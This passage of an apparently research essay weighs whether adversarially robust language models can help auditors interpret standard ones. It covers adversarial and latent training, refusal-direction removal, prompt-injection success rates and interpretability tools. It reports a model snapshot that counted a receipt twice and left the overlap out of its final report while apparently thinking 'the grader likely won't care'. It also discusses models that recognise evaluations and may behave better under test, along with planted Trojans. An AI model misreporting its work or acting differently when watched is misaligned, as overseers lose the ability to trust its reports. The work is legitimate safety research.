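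Nanda and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of similarity scores. The scores measure correlations between activations, which can't show what would happen if something changed. To extend a claim about features or mechanisms from a robust model to a standard one, a researcher has to change something in the standard network or its input.

For the purse example, the researcher could first look for a direction in the standard network's activations that predicts how strongly the robust network's buckle feature responds to a photograph. If no direction predicts this on new photographs, the standard network probably doesn't represent the feature as a single direction. If one does, the researcher could remove the activity along it and count the errors on purses. Errors should increase more than they do when the researcher removes a random direction with the same average activity. If they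 don't, the standard network may contain the information without using it.

Singla and colleagues list causal analysis as a future extension, so they haven't shown that the standard network has or uses a buckle feature. Augustin and colleagues don't test each visible change in their pictures separately on the standard classifier. In both cases, claims about the standard network's features remain unsupported, though claims about its answers can be sound.

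*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* tests a claim about errors more thoroughly. Pictures made without a robust classifier suggested that a standard ResNet-50 fails to recognise young bald eagles because their heads haven't yet turned white. The researchers found 50 new photographs of such birds online, and the network misclassified 88% of them. This confirms that the network has trouble with young eagles, but it is weaker evidence that head colour is the cause, because young eagles differ from adults in other ways too. Editing the same photographs to make the heads white would be a better test of the cause.

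Intervening on the buckle feature tests only a feature already found in the robust network, so it can't reveal features that only the standard network has. A feature dictionary shared by both networks could help find them. Each feature would have one vector in the standard network and another in the robust network. If the vector in the robust network had a length close to zero, the feature would belong to the standard network alone.

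The dictionary would also tend to miss faint features, because an autoencoder learns by reducing its reconstruction error, and a faint feature contributes little to that error however much it affects the answer. To check for this, the researcher would need to replace the standard network's activations with their reconstructions and confirm that its accuracy and vulnerability to attacks stayed about the same. If vulnerability fell sharply, the dictionary would probably have missed some non-robust features. Until someone has compared a given pair of networks this way, not finding a feature in the robust network, whether the planted Trojan or an ordinary shortcut, is no evidence that the standard one lacks it.

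Mechanisms are harder to match than features because the same behaviour may depend on different parts of each network. Training several versions from the same checkpoint, with increasingly strong attacks, could reduce this problem. A researcher could interpret the most robust version, then look for the same parts in the next most robust, where they should differ only slightly. The researcher would then test whether changing those parts has the same effect on the output. Repeating these steps could trace the mechanism back to the standard version or reveal the attack strength at which it stops working the same way.

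Elimadi's 2026 experiment provides matched GPT-2 models for this test, but its attack strengths leave a large gap between the standard model and the least robust adversarially trained version. A ten-step attack raises the standard model's loss by 1.642 and the adversarially trained version's by 0.655. More than three quarters of the total reduction in vulnerability occurs in this gap, but only about a quarter of the fall in the Greater-Than score does. A mechanism that changed along with vulnerability could change almost completely within the gap, and a researcher would need versions trained against weaker attacks to follow it.

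Elimadi doesn't report which edges the robust and standard versions of GPT-2 Small share, so an explanation of how the robust model picks the right name is still a hypothesis about the standard one.

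## What the choice means for interpreting frontier language models

The usual argument that robust image classifiers are easier to interpret is that they resist small pixel changes, which people don't notice. Because readers do notice changed words, researchers have had to redefine the attack for language models, and training against the new attack won't necessarily make a model easier to interpret.

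### From pixels to tokens

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but in text has to replace or add whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to fill 20 positions. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a leading search method needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to construct a single attack, so using it during training takes a great deal of computation.

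It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change. "The dose is safe" and "The dose is unsafe" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "Patients can take this amount without harm" shares no words with the first sentence but means roughly the same. Counting changed tokens would treat the dangerous change as small and the harmless one as large. Distances between embeddings can also understate a change in meaning, because words with opposite meanings occur in similar sentences and may get similar vectors.

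Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search by letting the attacker shift the embedding of each token, an approach that Elimadi later adapted for GPT-2 Small. They limit each shift to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Given a harmful request *x*, the attacker takes ten gradient steps to find the shifts δ that make a particular harmful reply *ŷ* as likely as possible. Training then makes a safe reply *y* more likely under attack and the harmful reply less likely:

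$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last term rewards good replies to ordinary requests, since a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

The method made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more robust to attacks that use real tokens. It needed about 1/299 of the computation of R2D2, an earlier method that searches for token attacks during training. But Xhonneux and colleagues tested robustness on only 40 harmful requests. A shifted embedding generally matches no token, so the training covers inputs that nobody can type. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether the protection extends to real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026)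 analyses a simplified model to explain why the protection might extend to real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adds some token attacks to the embedding attacks and needs a similar amount of computation.

Interpretability researchers have less reason to be optimistic about these methods than about their image counterparts. People don't perceive embeddings, so stability under small shifts in them doesn't obviously favour the features people use. The attacks also apply only to harmful requests, so a model can become robust to them by refusing more reliably, without changing how it handles other text. Elimadi's training instead applies attacks to ordinary web text.

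### Attacks on deeper layers

Latent adversarial training shifts activations in deeper layers, which are supposed to represent more abstract properties. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into an early part *f*, which turns a prompt into activations, and a later part *g*, which turns the activations into a reply. The attacker adds a change δ between the two:

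$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In the untargeted version, the attacker chooses δ to raise the loss on the desired reply *y*, while in the targeted version the attacker chooses δ to make a specific bad reply more likely. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, with a separate L2 limit for each.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with refusal training and embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The highest success rate among six kinds of attack was 48.8% before training, 14.3% after refusal training alone, and 6.8% after the combined training. The combined training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still find prompts by hand that got past the training.

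### What happens to the representations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained against embedding attacks, and one trained against attacks on its fourth layer. They gave each version 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded how the activations differed within each pair. They then split these differences into components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains.

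They also computed a "refusal direction" for each version by subtracting its average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes it refuse less often. The last column shows how often each version still refused with its own direction removed.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Refusals after removal |
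|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Trained against embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Trained against latent attacks | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Training with latent attacks concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless instructions in two components, which explain about 74% of the variation. Training with embedding attacks changed the pattern little. On this evidence, a researcher who wants a more compact representation of refusal would choose latent attacks. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that latent training makes a model easier to disable with its own refusal direction. The gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is too small to establish this, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but the gap between the latent-trained and embedding-trained models is clear.

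They then removed each direction from the other versions too. The direction from the latent-trained version reduced refusals most in all three, so it worked better on the ordinary chat model than that model's own direction did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about a standard model from a robust one, because the test measures the effect of changing the standard model's own internals. But Abbas and colleagues already knew that the chat model had the behaviour they were looking for, so the experiment doesn't show that a robust model can reveal an unknown behaviour in a standard one. It also doesn't show that people find a robust model's internals easier to read.

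### How robust frontier models are

The most detailed recent figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in an email, web page or other material that a model reads during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks built with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% against the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, testing its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

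An attacker is more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. When an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% and 23 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. Frontier models have become much harder to manipulate, but attacks still succeed, and much more often against some models than others.

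Part of the protection comes from outside the model. Anthropic runs checks that inspect incoming material for injected instructions, and in some products another classifier blocks dangerous actions. With the input checks on, the attacker succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios instead of 13. The model's weights are the same either way, so the improvement can't make its internals easier to interpret. Some of Anthropic's safety classifiers can also pass a conversation to Opus 4.8, and then an explanation of Opus 5 wouldn't account for the reply the user sees.

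Even without filters, resistance to prompt injection doesn't show that a model has the kind of robustness the interpretability argument requires. A model might resist injected instructions by tracking who wrote them and still be sensitive to small shifts in its embeddings. To find out whether Opus 5 resembles an adversarially trained network internally, researchers would have to test it under such shifts or compare its representations directly with those of one.

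### What laboratories interpret

For Opus 5, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. An automated investigator applied it to conversations that other monitoring had flagged and looked for descriptions that didn't match the model's stated reasoning. While auditing expenses in one task, the model counted a receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap, but it didn't do so in the final report. The autoencoder's description of that point in the reasoning included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt didn't mention a grader.

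The activations came from an earlier training snapshot, not the released model. A snapshot is also a proxy, so a claim about the released model needs the same kind of check as a claim based on a robust counterpart. The snapshot is probably a closer match because the released model was trained from it, but further training could still have changed the representation in question.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026, mostly concerns a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers confirmed key results on two other released models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ would affect the final layer at the same or a later position, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

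$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They multiply an activation by this matrix and convert the result into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. This gradient method gives readable results without adversarial training. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, much as averaging over noisy copies helped with image gradients. In roughly the first third of the layers, though, the lists are mostly uninterpretable.

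The researchers also tested whether the lists are faithful. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, found "Soccer" in the list, and swapped its direction for that of "Rugby". The model then named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers then split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder in only 5%. The lens therefore captures the part that determines what the model reports, even though that part typically accounts for just 6–7% of the representation's variance.

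The paper does include two specially trained models, but the researchers trained them to misbehave so they could test whether the lens would find something they knew was there. For one model, which tends to write malicious code, the lens's lists included "secretly" and "trick". In these examples, laboratories interpret the deployed model or a close relative, and use specially trained models to check their tools.

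### Models trained to be readable

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are the nearest parallel to robust models as subjects, because they too come from training that changes a network's internals. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small models trained on Python code, with as few as one in a thousand weights nonzero. The circuit that selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Each edge is a single weight, whereas an edge in Elimadi's graph connects whole components of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary dense models, where almost all weights are nonzero.

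A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Adversarial training adds far less computation to training and none to running the finished model. The OpenAI researchers have also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way.

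One of their findings does carry over to dense models. The sparse model's circuit for tracking nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which confirms the prediction on standard models, though they could be making it for a different reason.

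To study a particular dense model, the researchers train a sparse model to accompany it and connect the two with "bridges". At each stage of the network, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into sparse ones and a decoder translates them back. During training, the researchers also run hybrids that start the computation in one model and finish it in the other, and they penalise any difference between the hybrid's output and the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to do work that corresponds to the dense model's at each stage.

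So far, the researchers have tried bridges on two tasks with one four-layer dense model. In the first, they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change through the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to produce the other type. In the second, the model had to choose between a colon and a new line, and the effect was weaker. These tests show that some parts of the sparse model correspond to something that affects the dense model's output, but not that the bridge captures everything the dense model uses. Other researchers have questioned whether sparse circuits are faithful even to the sparse models.

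A robust model fine-tuned from a deployed model starts closer to it than a newly trained sparse model does, but adversarial training doesn't keep the robust model's computations aligned with the deployed model's. Researchers could add a bridge between the two to keep them aligned, or at least to measure how far they have diverged.

### What an auditor could conclude

Small robust models, like Elimadi's versions of GPT-2 Small, take little enough compute to be practical for basic research. An auditor can use them to test methods and form hypotheses, for example that robust training shortens the tail of weak contributions to a circuit. Results from these models don't support conclusions about any particular deployed model. Many behaviours that worry auditors, such as hiding an intention from a monitor, may not exist in a model this small, so the main risk is wasting effort on mechanisms that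 turn out not to matter.

A robust sibling, fine-tuned from the deployed checkpoint, is more relevant. Sheshadri and colleagues' training used about nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training alone, and took less than 12 hours on one processor. A frontier model would need far more computation, and the auditor would need access to its weights. If the auditor finds a suspicious direction in the sibling, they can remove it from the deployed model and see what changes, as Abbas and colleagues did with refusal. Light fine-tuning keeps the sibling close to the deployed model but may not make it much easier to interpret, while heavier training may change the mechanism the auditor wants to understand. In Elimadi's experiment, the score for completing dates fell by about a third.

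Finding nothing suspicious in the sibling would be much weaker evidence, because robust training may have removed a Trojan. Sheshadri and colleagues developed targeted latent training partly to remove Trojans, and they report that it does so more effectively than the preference training it builds on, even when nobody knows the trigger. But they also cite an experiment in which ordinary adversarial training strengthened a Trojan.

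Anthropic has already tested a specially trained version of a model to measure what Opus 5 could contribute to an influence campaign. That version had less training to refuse, so it is more likely than the released model to show a dangerous ability, and a low score is reassuring about the released model. An adversarially robust version may lack a dangerous behaviour that the released model has, so failing to find the behaviour there is less reassuring.

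None of these experiments tests this on a deployed model, so it is only an inference that it would happen with behaviours nobody planted. Recognition of tests is a plausible case. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5, when asked, could tell its evaluations from real use with 95% accuracy. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and recognises it from many faint cues in wording and layout, much as a standard image classifier combines faint patterns, robust training might weaken its response to those cues. The sibling would then behave the same way in tests and in use, while the deployed model would not. But researchers using the Jacobian lens have found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in models undergoing evaluation. If a model represents tests through such general concepts, the behaviour might well survive robust training.

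Deploying the robust model removes this risk, provided the auditor studies the final version. The developer would have to accept some loss of ability (2.5 percentage points on MMLU for Llama 3 8B) and the risk of excessive refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless requests.

The developer would also need evidence that the robust model is easier to interpret. The adversarial training experiments described here involved language models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none had people interpret the results. If the weights are public, a more concentrated representation can help attackers as well as auditors, because anyone who can edit the activations can remove a clear refusal direction. Training can also suppress a behaviour without removing it, so an auditor who found no trace of it in the model's replies would still have to check the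 activations.
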